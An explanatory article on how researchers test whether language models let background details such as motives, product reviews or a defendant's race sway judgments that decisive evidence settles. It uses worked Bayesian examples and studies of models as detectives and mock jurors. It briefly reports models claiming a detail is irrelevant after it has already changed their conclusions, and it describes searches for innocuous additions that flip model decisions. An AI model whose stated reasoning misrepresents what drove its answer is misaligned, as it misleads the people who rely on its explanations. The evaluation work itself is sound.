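# How language models weigh background context against decisive evidence in judgments

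## What should change a conclusion, and how to test whether it did

People use large language models to make judgments, such as whether a post breaks a rule, which product meets a specification, or who was at fault in an accident. These requests usually include a few facts that settle the answer and many that are only background. Researchers have tried to measure how much the background affects a model's answer, and to do that they first need a view of how much it should affect the answer.

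In a hypothetical case, a cash box disappears from a locked office between noon and one o'clock. Four people have keys, and at first they are equally suspect. One of them, Brandt, is deep in debt. Footage from a railway station an hour's drive away shows Brandt on the platform at half past twelve, and the police have verified the time and Brandt's identity. Did Brandt take the box?

The person in debt almost certainly did not take the money. The footage is *decisive evidence*, meaning that it settles the conclusion whatever the background context. The debts are *background context*, meaning information that should not change the conclusion, given the other facts and the question asked. The debts are also *probative*, a legal term for anything that makes a conclusion more or less probable, since a person who needs money has a reason to take it. They can be both because they make it more likely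 that the person took the money, but not by enough to outweigh the footage.

### The motive and the alibi in numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 25% becomes odds of 1 to 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule in this form:

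posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that a conclusion is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true, divided by how probable it is if the conclusion is false. A ratio above 1 supports the conclusion and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

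All the numbers for Brandt are illustrative. With four equally likely suspects, Brandt starts at 25%, or odds of 1/3. Suppose debts of this size are three times as common among guilty keyholders as among innocent ones. The odds become 1/3 × 3 = 1, or 50%. Now suppose footage like this is a hundred times less likely to turn up if Brandt took the box than if someone else did (a lookalike is always possible). The odds fall to 1/100, or about 1%. Without the debts, they would have fallen to 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300, or about 0.3%.

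| Probability that Brandt took the box | No footage | Verified footage from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known about debts | 25% | 0.3% |
| Debts known (ratio 3) | 50% | 1% |

The debts triple the odds of Brandt's guilt in both columns. This raises the probability by 25 percentage points without the footage, but by less than one point with it. Anyone prepared to clear Brandt at 0.3% would also do so at 1%, so the motive is evidence of guilt but doesn't change the conclusion.

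The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* describes two ways legal theorists measure probative value. One is the likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the rest of the evidence. The other is the posterior probability minus the prior probability, which depends heavily on what else the court has heard. The entry's example is a husband with a history of beating his wife. If she died falling down an escalator in a shopping mall, his history is unlikely to show that he was responsible. If she died of injuries at home, and the court must decide whether she fell or he struck her, the same history has considerable probative value.

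A detail with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing in either column. The accused's favourite colour, mentioned in the same entry, is such a detail, since guilty people presumably like blue about as often as innocent people do. Favourite colour is background context in any ordinary case, whereas Brandt's debts are background context only because the footage exists.

A fair test should allow a model the small shifts that relevant background justifies. A perfect reasoner should not change its estimate at all on learning Brandt's favourite colour, but on learning of the debts after seeing the footage, it should move by about two thirds of a percentage point, and a tester would be wrong to count that as a fault. Raising the probability for Brandt from 0.3% to 10% would require the debts to have a likelihood ratio above 30.

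Multiplying ratios like this assumes that the items of evidence are independent once guilt or innocence is given. Two security cameras pointed at the same spot break this assumption, because a passer-by who looks like the defendant on one will probably do so on the other. In the cash-box case, the assumption would fail if a debtor who planned a theft were also more likely to stage an alibi, which is one reason to insist that the police verified the footage. A mathematician wrongly assumed independence at the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins, a couple accused of a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, and multiplied the frequencies of a beard, a moustache, a ponytail and other features to reach 1 in 12 million. Men with beards often have moustaches too, and the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction.

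Some scholars also dispute that a ratio of 1 means irrelevance. In Ronald Allen's counterexample, a witness saw a murder defendant driving to the small town where the killing took place. The prosecution says he went to kill, the defence says he went to visit his mother, and the drive is equally probable on both accounts. Yet any judge would admit the drive as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that the ratio depends on which hypotheses one compares. The drive doesn't favour either account of why he went, but it helps establish that he was in town, and he could not have committed the murder otherwise. Anyone who calls evidence irrelevant when testing a language model therefore needs to state the question and the answers being compared.

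### Relevance to the subject and relevance to the decision

Under Rule 401 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence (2011), evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact more or less probable and that fact matters to deciding the case. The committee behind the rule noted that relevance exists only as a relation between an item of evidence and a matter to be proved, not as a property of the item itself. It quoted the maxim "A brick is not a wall" in support of a deliberately low standard.

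A motive easily meets that standard when the question is who committed a crime. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Motive* (2016), a standard criminal jury instruction, the prosecution need not prove a motive, but having one may tend to show guilt. Relationships can also count as evidence. New York Courts' *Motive to Commit Offense* cites a trial for the attempted murder of two police officers in which the court properly admitted the defendant's ties to the Black Liberation Army, and the stated hostility to the police, as evidence of motive.

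The same motive can become irrelevant when the question changes. Under *CALCRIM (Jury Instructions) § 370*, a judge should not give California's motive instruction when the defendant admits the crime and argues only entrapment, roughly the claim that the police induced it. Whether the defendant committed the crime is then not in dispute, so there is nothing for motive to help decide.

In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) point out that a passage given to a language model can be relevant to the subject without being relevant to the decision. In one of their test cases, a shopper wants the cheapest charger that delivers at least 65 watts, has two USB ports and an Australian plug, and costs no more than A$60. Charger A costs A$49 and delivers 65 watts. Charger B costs A$44 and delivers 60. Both have the ports and the plug, but only A delivers enough power, so A is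 the right answer. The model may also receive customer reviews that praise Charger B for its compact box, legible labels and courteous customer service. These reviews are on the subject because they concern one of the two products, but they have no bearing on the shopper's criteria. If the shopper had asked which charger comes in the tidier box, the reviews would be the evidence and the wattage would be background.

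Zheng and colleagues define the correct answer as a function of only the selection rule and the facts stated in the task, so adding reviews cannot change it. To keep this true in practice, they withheld prices and specifications from the model that wrote the reviews, then read all 288 review snippets to confirm that none altered a price, a specification or a product's eligibility.

### Where answer probabilities come from

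A detail can push a model most of the way towards another answer without changing its final answer, so testers look at probabilities. A language model works in *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The software then picks the next token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. If the question calls for "yes" or "no", a tester with access to the scores can work out how probable each word was before the model answered.

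*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) uses the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" as its measure. This difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" to "no", so 0 means even odds, 1.1 means about 3 to 1 in favour of "yes", and −4.6 means about 100 to 1 against.

The choice of scale matters more than one might expect. Since multiplying odds is the same as adding logarithms, a sound reasoner would move by 1.1 logits on hearing of Brandt's debts whether or not the footage was in the file, while the movement in percentage points would be large in one case and tiny in the other. For a detail whose proper ratio is 1, such as an applicant's race in a loan decision, the correct movement is zero on either scale. For a motive, percentage points are closer to what people care about, namely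 whether the conclusion is in danger. (All this treats answer probabilities as if they were degrees of belief. Strictly, they describe only how likely the model is to print each answer.)

An answer label such as "(A)" or "(B)" may be two or three tokens long, so Zheng and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of each label's tokens, then rescale the two totals so that the options' probabilities sum to 100%. Their tests of choices between a cautious and a less cautious action are the only ones that include commercial models. In those tests, they instead asked for each answer ten times and counted how often the model chose each option.

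Many models can also write step-by-step reasoning, often called *chain of thought*, before or with the answer. This text becomes part of the input the model uses to compute its answer. The reasoning can differ between runs on the same case and lead to different answer probabilities, so a tester has to sample the whole process several times. Zheng and colleagues kept separate reasoning off in their main comparisons, setting the commercial models' reasoning effort to none. In one further comparison, they let Qwen3-32B write up to 8,192 tokens before answering. Results with reasoning off may not hold with it on, and vice versa.

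### The paired test, step by step

A *paired test* gives a model the same case with and without one added detail and compares the answers. With small variations, the procedure runs like this:

1. Write a case that contains the deciding facts, and keep those facts, the question and the options identical in both versions.
2. Add one detail to one version. Zheng and colleagues put the passage in a message of its own before the task, and the baseline version simply lacks that message.
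3. Run every version in a fresh conversation, so that nothing carries over from one to the next.
4. Repeat both versions with the answer options in the opposite order and with several wordings of the instructions.
5. Match each run with its twin, subtract the baseline, and average the differences.

The effect of the detail on a given answer, in percentage points, is

Δ = 100 × (v with the detail − v at baseline)

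where v is the probability, or the share of samples, with which the model gives that answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise from 4% to 19% is an effect of 15 points.

Testers need to reverse the options because models can favour an answer for its place in the list. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when "yes" comes first, a model blames Brandt 10% of the time at baseline and 28% when the debts are mentioned. When "yes" comes second, the figures are 2% and 8%. Mentioning the debts then raises blame by 18 points in one order and 6 in the other, an average of 12. A tester who compared the debts version in one order with the baseline in the other could report a rise of 26 points or a fall of 2. In their tests of cautious and less cautious choices, Zheng and colleagues present every task in both orders and six formats, which makes twelve presentations per task.

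Christian and Mazor use the term "blinded baseline" for the answer a model gives without the detail, and they point out that research on people has no equivalent. A human judge can't forget a fact on demand and decide the same case again, so researchers can seldom show that a particular human verdict was biased. With a language model, they can run the same case with and without the detail and measure the difference for that one case.

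The reliability of an average depends on how many different cases it covers. Ten samples on one task are little evidence of how the model would treat other tasks. Zheng and colleagues therefore computed their confidence intervals on these choices by resampling whole tasks at random 20,000 times, keeping all the runs from each task together.

A test also needs to confirm that the added detail doesn't change the correct answer. *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies small decision models, which return a probability for each option on a fixed list. It defines an answer-preserving addition as background or procedural detail that fits the input without changing its correct answer, and searches for additions of this kind that turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. After an automatic check filtered the candidates, three independent annotators read 250 successful additions mixed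 with 100 unsuccessful ones, without knowing which were which or what the models had answered. By majority vote, 91.6% of the successful additions were natural, preserved the correct answer and contained no decisive evidence for another one, compared with 93.0% of the unsuccessful additions. The successful additions therefore did not, on the whole, work by introducing real evidence. About 21 of the 250 failed at least one of these criteria, and a few of those may have given the model a fair reason to change its answer.

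### Neutral text as a control

Adding a detail makes the input longer, may move the question further from the facts, and introduces a topic that wasn't in the baseline. Any of these changes could shift an answer even if the detail's content had no effect.

Statements placed before a question can make a model less accurate, at least if the model is small. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the LRE dataset fell from 79.4% to 22.4% when a false statement preceded the question. True statements also lowered accuracy, though by less. The model's own earlier answer to the same question lowered it too, though that answer almost certainly gave the model no new information.

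A third version of the case addresses this by replacing the detail with neutral text of a similar kind. Zheng and colleagues did this in tasks built on Reddit opinions about buying or renting a home, wind or nuclear power, and remote or office work. For each task they found two neutral passages, one on the topic (for housing, an explanation of how apartments differ from condominiums) and one off it (baking, embroidery, astronomy). Averaged over five open-weight models, the on-topic neutral passages about work raised the preference for remote work by 7.87 points. The confidence interval runs from −2.19 to 16.61, so the true shift may be zero.

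Even so, that uncertain shift makes a large difference to the estimates. Opinions in favour of remote work raised the probability of choosing it by 12 points compared with the neutral passage, and opinions in favour of the office raised the probability of choosing the office by 16 points. Compared with no passage, the increases were about 20 and 8 points. The gap between the two opinion conditions is 27.83 points whichever baseline is used. Comparing two opposed details directly is therefore useful when the right neutral text is in doubt, although it cannot show how much each detail contributed to the gap.

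Adding a neutral condition can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports the probability that several models assigned to the verdict "It's wrong" for short moral scenarios, alone and with positive, neutral or negative text added. GPT-4.1 averaged 29.0% with nothing added and 32.8% with negative text, so the negative text seems to have made it slightly harsher. But it averaged 35.5% with neutral text, and compared with that, the negative text made it slightly more lenient. Differences this small could be noise, but a test without the neutral condition would have shown only the apparent increase in harshness.

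Tests need separate controls for the length and position of the context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests whether models repeat a false statement they are shown, such as one about a country's capital, or give the answer from their training. All 31 models were more likely to repeat the falsehood after a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated it than after a bare statement. Either the passage's content or its length alone could explain this. To separate these explanations, the experimenters kept the statement and the question fixed and inserted filler of a set number of tokens between them, before both, or split around the statement.

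As a neutral control, Xu and colleagues had a model write one extra sentence without telling it which wrong option they were tracking. Adding the sentence moved 2.2% of correct decisions by Jev, a commercial decision model, to that option (11 of 508), and 8.4% of those by a plain Qwen3-1.7B (24 of 285). A specially chosen addition has to move decisions more often than this to show that the choice made a difference.

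### Net shifts, sizes of change and errors

Suppose an added detail raises the probability of "yes" by 20 points in five cases and lowers it by 20 in five others. The net directional shift, which is the average of the changes, is zero, but the average size of the changes, ignoring their sign, is 20 points. A tester looking for prejudice against a group wants the net shift, because prejudice pushes answers in one direction. A person whose own case is among the ten has more reason to care about the size. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Christian and Mazor found that an attempt to make GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disregard race and gender removed the measurable differences between groups but moved individual answers further from the blinded baseline.

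Random variation between samples cancels out in the net shift, which averages signed differences, but it inflates the average size of change, which counts every difference as positive. If the tester estimates each probability from ten samples, even two runs of the identical prompt will show some average change. To account for this, the tester can run the baseline twice and report the average size of change between the two runs.

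Neither measure alone counts mistakes. In one of the everyday choices that Zheng and colleagues set, an arts centre has a new folding sequence for eighty sets of greeting cards and can try it on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. The added passage is an insurer's digest of trouble with new procedures in factories and repair shops elsewhere. Passages like this shifted choices considerably (by nearly 50 points on average in the strongest case, GPT-5.6 Sol with separate reasoning off), but the task has no correct answer, and a sensible person might well think that such trouble is some reason, though a weak one, for caution with cards too. The digest's disclaimer that its records do not establish conditions outside the sampled sector makes the shift look excessive, but it doesn't make either choice wrong.

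In the charger example, Charger A is the only correct answer under the specifications and the rule. A model that becomes more likely to choose Charger B after reading about its packaging has moved towards an error, but it makes the error only if it chooses B. If the probability of the correct charger falls from 95% to 80%, the shift is harmful, but the model's most probable answer is still right. Xu and colleagues count only completed changes, in which the model starts with the right answer and ends with the particular wrong option they chose beforehand.

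### Checking that relevant evidence still moves the answer

A model that never changed its answers would pass every test described so far, but it would be useless, because some of the documents it is given should affect its answer. The paired test therefore needs a second version, in which the tester again keeps the case fixed and adds one item, but chooses an item that ought to change the answer. The formula should then return a large effect in the right direction. In the cash-box case, the added item might be a police discovery that the station clock was two hours slow.

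*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) applies both checks to models that grade whether a request or a reply is safe. The graders received either an explanation of the user's request or unrelated text. The unrelated text barely changed accuracy for most of them. The explanations consistently helped on one set of prompts, NovelPrompts, so there the graders were using relevant context and ignoring the rest. On another set, MultilingualPrompts, the explanations had no significant effect, which makes the small effect of unrelated text harder to interpret.

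For motives, the cash-box table suggests combining the two checks by running all four versions, with and without the debts and with and without the footage. A sound reasoner should give weight to the debts when nothing else sets Brandt apart, and almost none once the footage is added. A model that stays near 25% in all four versions has used neither the debts nor the footage. A model that drops from 50% to 40% when the footage is added has taken the alibi into account but given it far too little weight. A test that used only the two versions with footage could not distinguish this from giving the alibi no weight at all.

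## Motives and relationships in criminal cases

Murder mysteries are convenient for studying how motives affect a model's judgment, because a story can reveal who hated the victim without revealing who killed them. In *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) gave language models stories of this kind and varied what the models learned about the people in them. They first neutralised the stories, then added a detail about gender, race or a relationship, which they call a persona.

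A *relational cue* is a detail about the relationship between people in a case, such as friendship, kinship or hostility. A *motive-like cue* is a detail that suggests why someone might have acted, without showing that they did. A long feud with the victim is both. Being the victim's cousin is only a relational cue, unless, for example, the cousin stands to inherit.

The added details influenced every model in the study. Details about race and gender disturbed the models' reasoning relatively little, while details about relationships, especially hostile ones, disturbed it significantly more. The largest model was the most stable, but several smaller models were more stable than much larger ones.

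All of the models would call the added detail irrelevant to the judgment even when it had already influenced their conclusions. Even when a model kept the correct conclusion, the detail often appeared throughout its reasoning. Lee and colleagues therefore want tests to cover the reasoning as well as the answer. They also suspect that training has addressed bias about identity but neglected bias about relationships.

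The study treats all these details as irrelevant to the essence of the case. This is easy to accept for race but needs an argument for a hostile relationship, since detectives have good reason to ask whether the victim had enemies.

### When hostility is a fair reason for suspicion

A feud with the victim is background context, like Brandt's debts in the cash-box case. Without the footage, the debts made Brandt the most likely thief, so a model could reasonably have named Brandt as its best guess. But a model that had the footage would have been clearly wrong to switch to Brandt because of the debts.

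Whether a change of answer is sensible or indefensible therefore depends on how much evidence was left in the story after the researchers neutralised it. If the neutral version did not settle who the culprit was, shifting towards the victim's enemy follows from Bayes' rule.

The comparison between types of detail also doesn't show whether models give motives too much weight. A sound reasoner would shift its judgment a good deal on learning of a feud in an open case, and not at all on learning a suspect's race in a case where race has no connection with the crime. It would therefore produce the same ranking that Lee and colleagues found, with hostility at the top, and so would a model that overweights motives. The finding that every model was affected doesn't distinguish the two either. Comparing the size of each shift with the size that the evidence justifies would help.

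(Gender is a more awkward case than race. Men commit most murders, so on statistics alone a suspect's sex is slightly probative. The usual objection to counting it is that people should not be suspected for belonging to a group, which is an objection about fairness and would stand even if the arithmetic were right.)

The finding about what models write is harder to explain away, because a model that calls the feud irrelevant but changes its conclusion because of it has made a mistake whether or not the feud is relevant. Either the feud has some bearing on the case and the model has misdescribed the evidence, or it has none and the model has misjudged the case.

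The finding about disturbed reasoning depends on what counts as a disturbance. A model may mention a feud, check whether it fits the other evidence and perhaps set it aside, as a good detective would. This changes the written reasoning, but it isn't a fault. The worry is that the feud will change how the model interprets everything else, so that it starts to treat an ordinary visit as planning and an ordinary silence as a sign of guilt. This matters even when the final answer stays the same, because an investigator may use the reasoning to decide whom to interview next, and because the same bias could change the answer in a closer case.

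### What a fixed culprit adds

Problems with only one right answer offer the simplest way to separate an error from a fair update. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2026) uses such problems to study gender stereotypes. In a logic grid puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who goes with which attribute, and a program can verify the solution. The study's puzzle set, PRIME, includes three versions of each puzzle with the same underlying structure. The solution fits a stereotype in one version and goes against it in another, while the third version is neutral.

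Models from several families reasoned more accurately when the solution matched the stereotype. This is not a reasonable use of background knowledge, because the clues settle the answer in all three versions. The result also qualifies the stability that Lee and colleagues report for gender, which was only relative to hostility. A detail can have little effect on a murder inquiry and still interfere with a long chain of deductions about who holds which job.

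The same three-way design would work for motives. A tester could write a mystery whose evidence identifies the culprit, then prepare three versions: one in which the culprit had quarrelled with the victim, one in which an innocent suspect had, and one with no quarrel. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model names the right person 90% of the time in the first version, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. Average accuracy across the two versions with a quarrel is 80%, the same as in the version without one. But the 20-point gap between those two versions shows that the quarrel determines some of the model's answers.

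Lee and colleagues write of conclusions that models "correctly maintained", which implies that there was a right answer, so abandoning the conclusion in those stories would be an error. How serious an error depends on how strongly the remaining evidence pointed to the culprit. Switching to the victim's enemy is a more serious error when the original suspect was 99% likely to be guilty than when the likelihood was 55%.

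### Motive in court and in detective puzzles

Criminal courts give motive a limited role. Liability usually depends on what the accused did and with what state of mind, not on why they did it. Someone who poisons a relative out of pity and someone who does it for the inheritance both intend to kill. California's jury instruction therefore does not require the prosecution to prove a motive.

In experiments by Liefgreen, Yousif, Keil and Lagnado, people preferred explanations of crimes that included a motive. Preferring an explanation is not the same as convicting someone because of it, so the experiments don't show that people would make the models' mistakes. But they make it less surprising that writers of detective puzzles, whose readers expect a reason for the crime, treat the motive as part of the proof.

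*MuSR* (2023), a widely used benchmark (a standard set of test problems with known answers), contains synthetic murder mysteries. Each story starts from three facts about each suspect. The culprit is the only suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. An innocent suspect lacks one of these and has a "suspicious fact" instead, such as belonging to a gang. The suspicious fact is meant to be irrelevant to the murder and doesn't change the correct answer. The story then builds up the remaining facts step by step. For example, a suspect may have had the opportunity to kill someone in a study because they had a key to the room, and the story may explain how they got it.

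Gang membership might well be admissible in court as evidence of a motive, but under MuSR's rules it has no bearing on the answer. Unlike an open mystery, the benchmark can therefore include a detail that looks incriminating without affecting which answer is correct.

In a story with two suspects, whichever of means, motive and opportunity the innocent suspect lacks decides the case. Motive is decisive evidence if the innocent suspect has none, but if both suspects have one, it is background context and the solver has to look at means or opportunity. There is no way to know in advance which of the three will be decisive, so a model has to check all of them for both suspects.

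Adding relationships to MuSR's stories can also make the answer key wrong. If an innocent suspect lacks only a motive, an old grudge against the victim gives that suspect means, motive and opportunity, so the story has two culprits under MuSR's rule. A model that wavers between them is reading the story correctly, but the answer key still names only one. A tester can avoid this by giving the grudge to a suspect who already has a motive but lacks an opportunity.

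### An instruction to look for motive

In one of the MuSR stories, someone kills a dancer called Nathaniel with a blowgun dart in his studio. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests in which models look for the best explanation of some evidence, uses the story as a worked example. Its instruction directs the model to means, motive and opportunity, and adds that "the culprit is the suspect all three converge on". A model that gives motive a third of its attention is therefore following the instruction.

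One suspect, Homer, owns several blowguns and learned to use them in the special forces. Nathaniel had confronted him about irregularities in the accounts, and Homer had received letters demanding large sums, which the police traced to Nathaniel. The other suspect, Clara, regularly hits the bullseye at darts and has an antique blowgun over her mantelpiece. Nathaniel had taken her pearl necklace, and she had lost her money to a fraudulent charity he ran. Both suspects have the means and a strong motive, so these don't show which of them did it. The answer is Clara because a witness saw her near the studio shortly before the killing, and nothing in the story places Homer there.

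Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, told to write out its reasoning, chose Clara. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the reasoning and marked four of its six steps as unhelpful, including the last, which was only about Homer. Salimi and colleagues conclude that the answer was disconnected from the reasoning. This seems harsh, because according to the last step no detail places Homer at the scene, and under the instruction's rule that is enough to eliminate him and leave Clara. The researchers also criticise the early confusion over whether Homer is a janitor or a financial adviser, but the story describes him as both.

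The case is only an illustration, since MuSR is not among the 27 datasets on which Salimi and colleagues report scores. It shows that reasoning is hard to grade as sound or unsound when eliminating the other suspect can produce the correct answer.

### The bleach case

In a second MuSR story, motive does decide the answer. Someone has poisoned Murray with bleach, and both suspects, Chris and Gloria, had access to it. The story places Chris, a coach, in the building during office hours and mentions a three-year-old report about a player who accidentally swallowed cleaning fluid. The answer is Gloria, who had a reason to want revenge because Murray had leaked her choreography to a rival troupe.

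In *ABACUS*, Wang and Zang (2026) gave this story to Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot AI, with its reasoning set to maximum. Kimi chose Chris, relying on the office hours and treating the old report as a possible motive. It suggested that Murray might have threatened to expose Chris or been blackmailing him. The story contains no threat from Murray, and it describes the earlier poisoning as an accident.

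Kimi's mistake was therefore to infer a motive for Chris by filling in the missing parts of a motive-like cue. Gloria had the only stated motive, so a model that gave too much weight to stated motives would still have picked the right suspect. The old report looks very much like one of MuSR's suspicious facts.

Wang and Zang compared this with a more mechanical method. Kimi first reads 20 solved mysteries, then writes a fixed list of questions and a short program that combines the answers. A much smaller model, Kev-4B, answers the questions for each new story. Like Jev, it is a decision model and writes no reasoning. In this case it rated the strength of each suspect's means, opportunity and motive separately. The program counts strong support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0, then averages these values, weighted by Kev-4B's probabilities. For Gloria's motive, Kev-4B gave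 strong support a probability of 0.861 and partial support a probability of 0.078, so the score is 0.861 + 0.5 × 0.078 = 0.900.

| | Chris | Gloria | Gloria's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Opportunity | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Motive | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Total (added before rounding) | 1.55 | 2.37 | 0.82 |

Motive supplies 0.67 of the 0.82-point margin, or about 82%. On these figures, Gloria would still win by about 0.15 without it. But the opportunity scores are doubtful, as Wang and Zang point out, because Kev-4B rated Gloria's opportunity higher even though the story explicitly ties Chris to the office hours. If Chris's opportunity score were 1, he would lead on means and opportunity together by 1.77 to 1.47, and only the motive would put Gloria back in front. If he also had an invented motive as strong as hers, he would win by 2.67 to 2.37. This comes close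 to Kimi's argument, so the separate scores show exactly which step went wrong.

Scoring the factors one at a time makes it harder to start from a suspicion and then look for a motive that fits it. Kev-4B had to score Chris's motive separately, and it assigned a 62% probability to Chris having none.

Wang and Zang chose the case because it explains their method well, and Kimi answered each story only once, so another run might have gone differently. Over 200 murder mysteries, the two approaches did about equally well:

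| Method | Correct culprit |
|---|---|
| Kev-4B, asked directly | 54.0% |
| Kev-4B, asked directly with an optimised instruction | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with long written reasoning | 67.5% |
| Kimi K3, with maximum reasoning | 84.5% |
| Kev-4B, with separate questions and a program | 86.7% |

Models that were weak to begin with benefited most. Clef-Flash, another model of Kev-4B's type, found 93.0% of the culprits when asked directly and 91.0% with the separate questions. When the experimenters replaced Kev-4B's readings with compatible readings from other stories, accuracy fell to 49.8%, about what guessing between two suspects would give. The program therefore needs the facts of each story and can't find the culprit from the structure alone.

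Giving Kev-4B the procedure as text to follow in a single judgment raised accuracy only to 61.7%, so most of the improvement came from making the judgments separately. Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, report a related result for ten language models on the same benchmark. Their method borrows techniques that criminal investigators and intelligence analysts use to compare competing explanations, and it beat general-purpose reasoning strategies on every model. Structuring the hypotheses accounted for 89% of the improvement that remained after filtering the information.

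Adding up scores for means, motive and opportunity lets a strong motive offset an alibi, a weakness that MuSR's stories are unlikely to expose. Brandt, the keyholder who was an hour's drive away, would get 1 for means, 1 for motive and 0 for opportunity, a total of 2. A colleague with a key, an hour alone in the office and no known motive would also get 2.

Multiplying the scores would clear Brandt, but it would also clear the colleague, because a single zero makes the product zero. Neither formula captures the legal rule, under which guilt requires opportunity but motive is only a reason for suspicion. In MuSR the culprit always has means, motive and opportunity, so this difference seldom matters. Wang and Zang found that a simple weighted sum scored exactly as well on the murder mysteries as the programs Kimi had designed, but a method that does well on these stories could still mishandle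 an alibi.

### Puzzles where motive is a distraction

Not all detective benchmarks share MuSR's rule. *AbductionBench* also includes True Detective, a set of longer puzzles, and Salimi and colleagues warn in one of their instructions for it that "the obvious reading is usually wrong". In a puzzle about a department store, the victim turns out to be a career mobster, and the store's security officer concludes that another criminal killed him. This suggests a motive but doesn't connect it to any of the customers on the list. The timeline implicates one of them, Justin Tanner. The victim was alive at 10:36. Tanner took a sweater into the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04 without buying it, and the salesman found the body a few minutes later.

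OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna called Tanner a likely suspect in its written reasoning but then gave Ed Puckett as its answer, even though Puckett had left the dressing room before the victim was last seen alive. No tempting motive explains this error. Models also make mistakes about who was where, so a test of whether motives mislead them must also measure how often they fail when no motive is present.

Another puzzle in the set is closer to the bleach case. Someone steals a signed book, and the answer is Uncle Ezra, who alone controlled its hiding place. In one run, GPT-5.6-Luna chose Rusty. It started from his special attachment to the book, connected a note found in chapter 16 with his known interest in that chapter, and treated his sadness at the first apparent theft as a further sign of guilt. An innocent person who loved the book would also be sad, so this hardly counts against him. In a second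 run, the same model chose Ezra, mainly because he had access to the book and knew when the others were distracted. It also suggested his love of practical jokes as a motive.

Both runs used the same story and the same model, but they started from different facts and reached different suspects. Two runs are far too few to show that starting from the attachment caused the error, but they clearly illustrate the more worrying kind of disturbance, in which the model interprets everything that follows in light of an early suspicion.

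Language models can also stick with an early suspicion when evidence arrives in stages, as it does in a real investigation. Salimi and colleagues tested this by asking eight models to name the group responsible for cyberattacks. Each model handled 50 cases with built-in reasoning turned off (or set to its minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, where it can't be turned off). Each case had 15 to 25 items of evidence, including the attacker's profile and motivation, techniques and documented incidents. The evidence came in four to six instalments, and the model named a group after each one. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. Only 7 runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and 2 went from right to wrong.

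Some of this persistence is reasonable, because a model that starts with the right answer should keep it. However, most of the models started with a wrong answer, and later evidence rarely led them to correct it. The experiment kept the items in their original order, so it does not show whether a stated motive makes a model hold to its first guess more firmly than a technical detail would. Rerunning each case with the motive in the last instalment would test this.

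## Personal details and mood in legal and moral verdicts

Unlike the detective stories above, trials and moral disputes usually have no answer key, so researchers compare a model's verdicts on two versions of a case that differ in one detail. The results are harder to interpret when that detail might be a fair reason for a different verdict.

### Language models as mock jurors

In a mock-jury experiment, people read a trial transcript and give a verdict as if they were jurors. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, repeated a 2023 mock-jury experiment with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The transcript described a sexual-assault trial and had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White), the defendant's job (landscaper or dentist), the number of people making allegations (one or five) and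 the time between the alleged assault and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model judged every version 32 times in separate conversations, which gave 2,304 responses.

On average, the models put the probability of guilt at about 64%, compared with 59% for the people in the original experiment. Yet the models returned guilty verdicts in only 21% of cases, compared with 49% for the people. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models required stronger proof than people did. If the probability ratings roughly follow a bell curve, these figures imply that people convicted above about 59% and the models above about 74%.

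The 21% is an average over very different models. In one regression, Claude's odds of convicting a landscaper were about 1.5% of o1's, so nearly all the guilty verdicts must have come from GPT-4o and o1.

| Change to the case | Models' odds of a guilty verdict | People in the original experiment |
|---|---|---|
| White defendant instead of Black | × 1.58 | Also harsher on White defendants |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | × 1.25 | No robust effect |
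| Five accusers instead of one | × 18.16 | Also harsher with five |
| Reported after 5 years instead of 35 | × 1.60 | No robust effect |

Race and occupation are background context in this trial, since neither bears on what happened. Multiplying the odds by 1.58 would raise a 20% chance of conviction to 28%, a serious difference for a defendant. GPT-4o and o1 rated White defendants as more likely to be guilty, while Claude showed no significant difference. Sun and colleagues had expected o1 to show less bias than the others because it reasons better, but its ratings also changed the most with the number of accusers and the delay.

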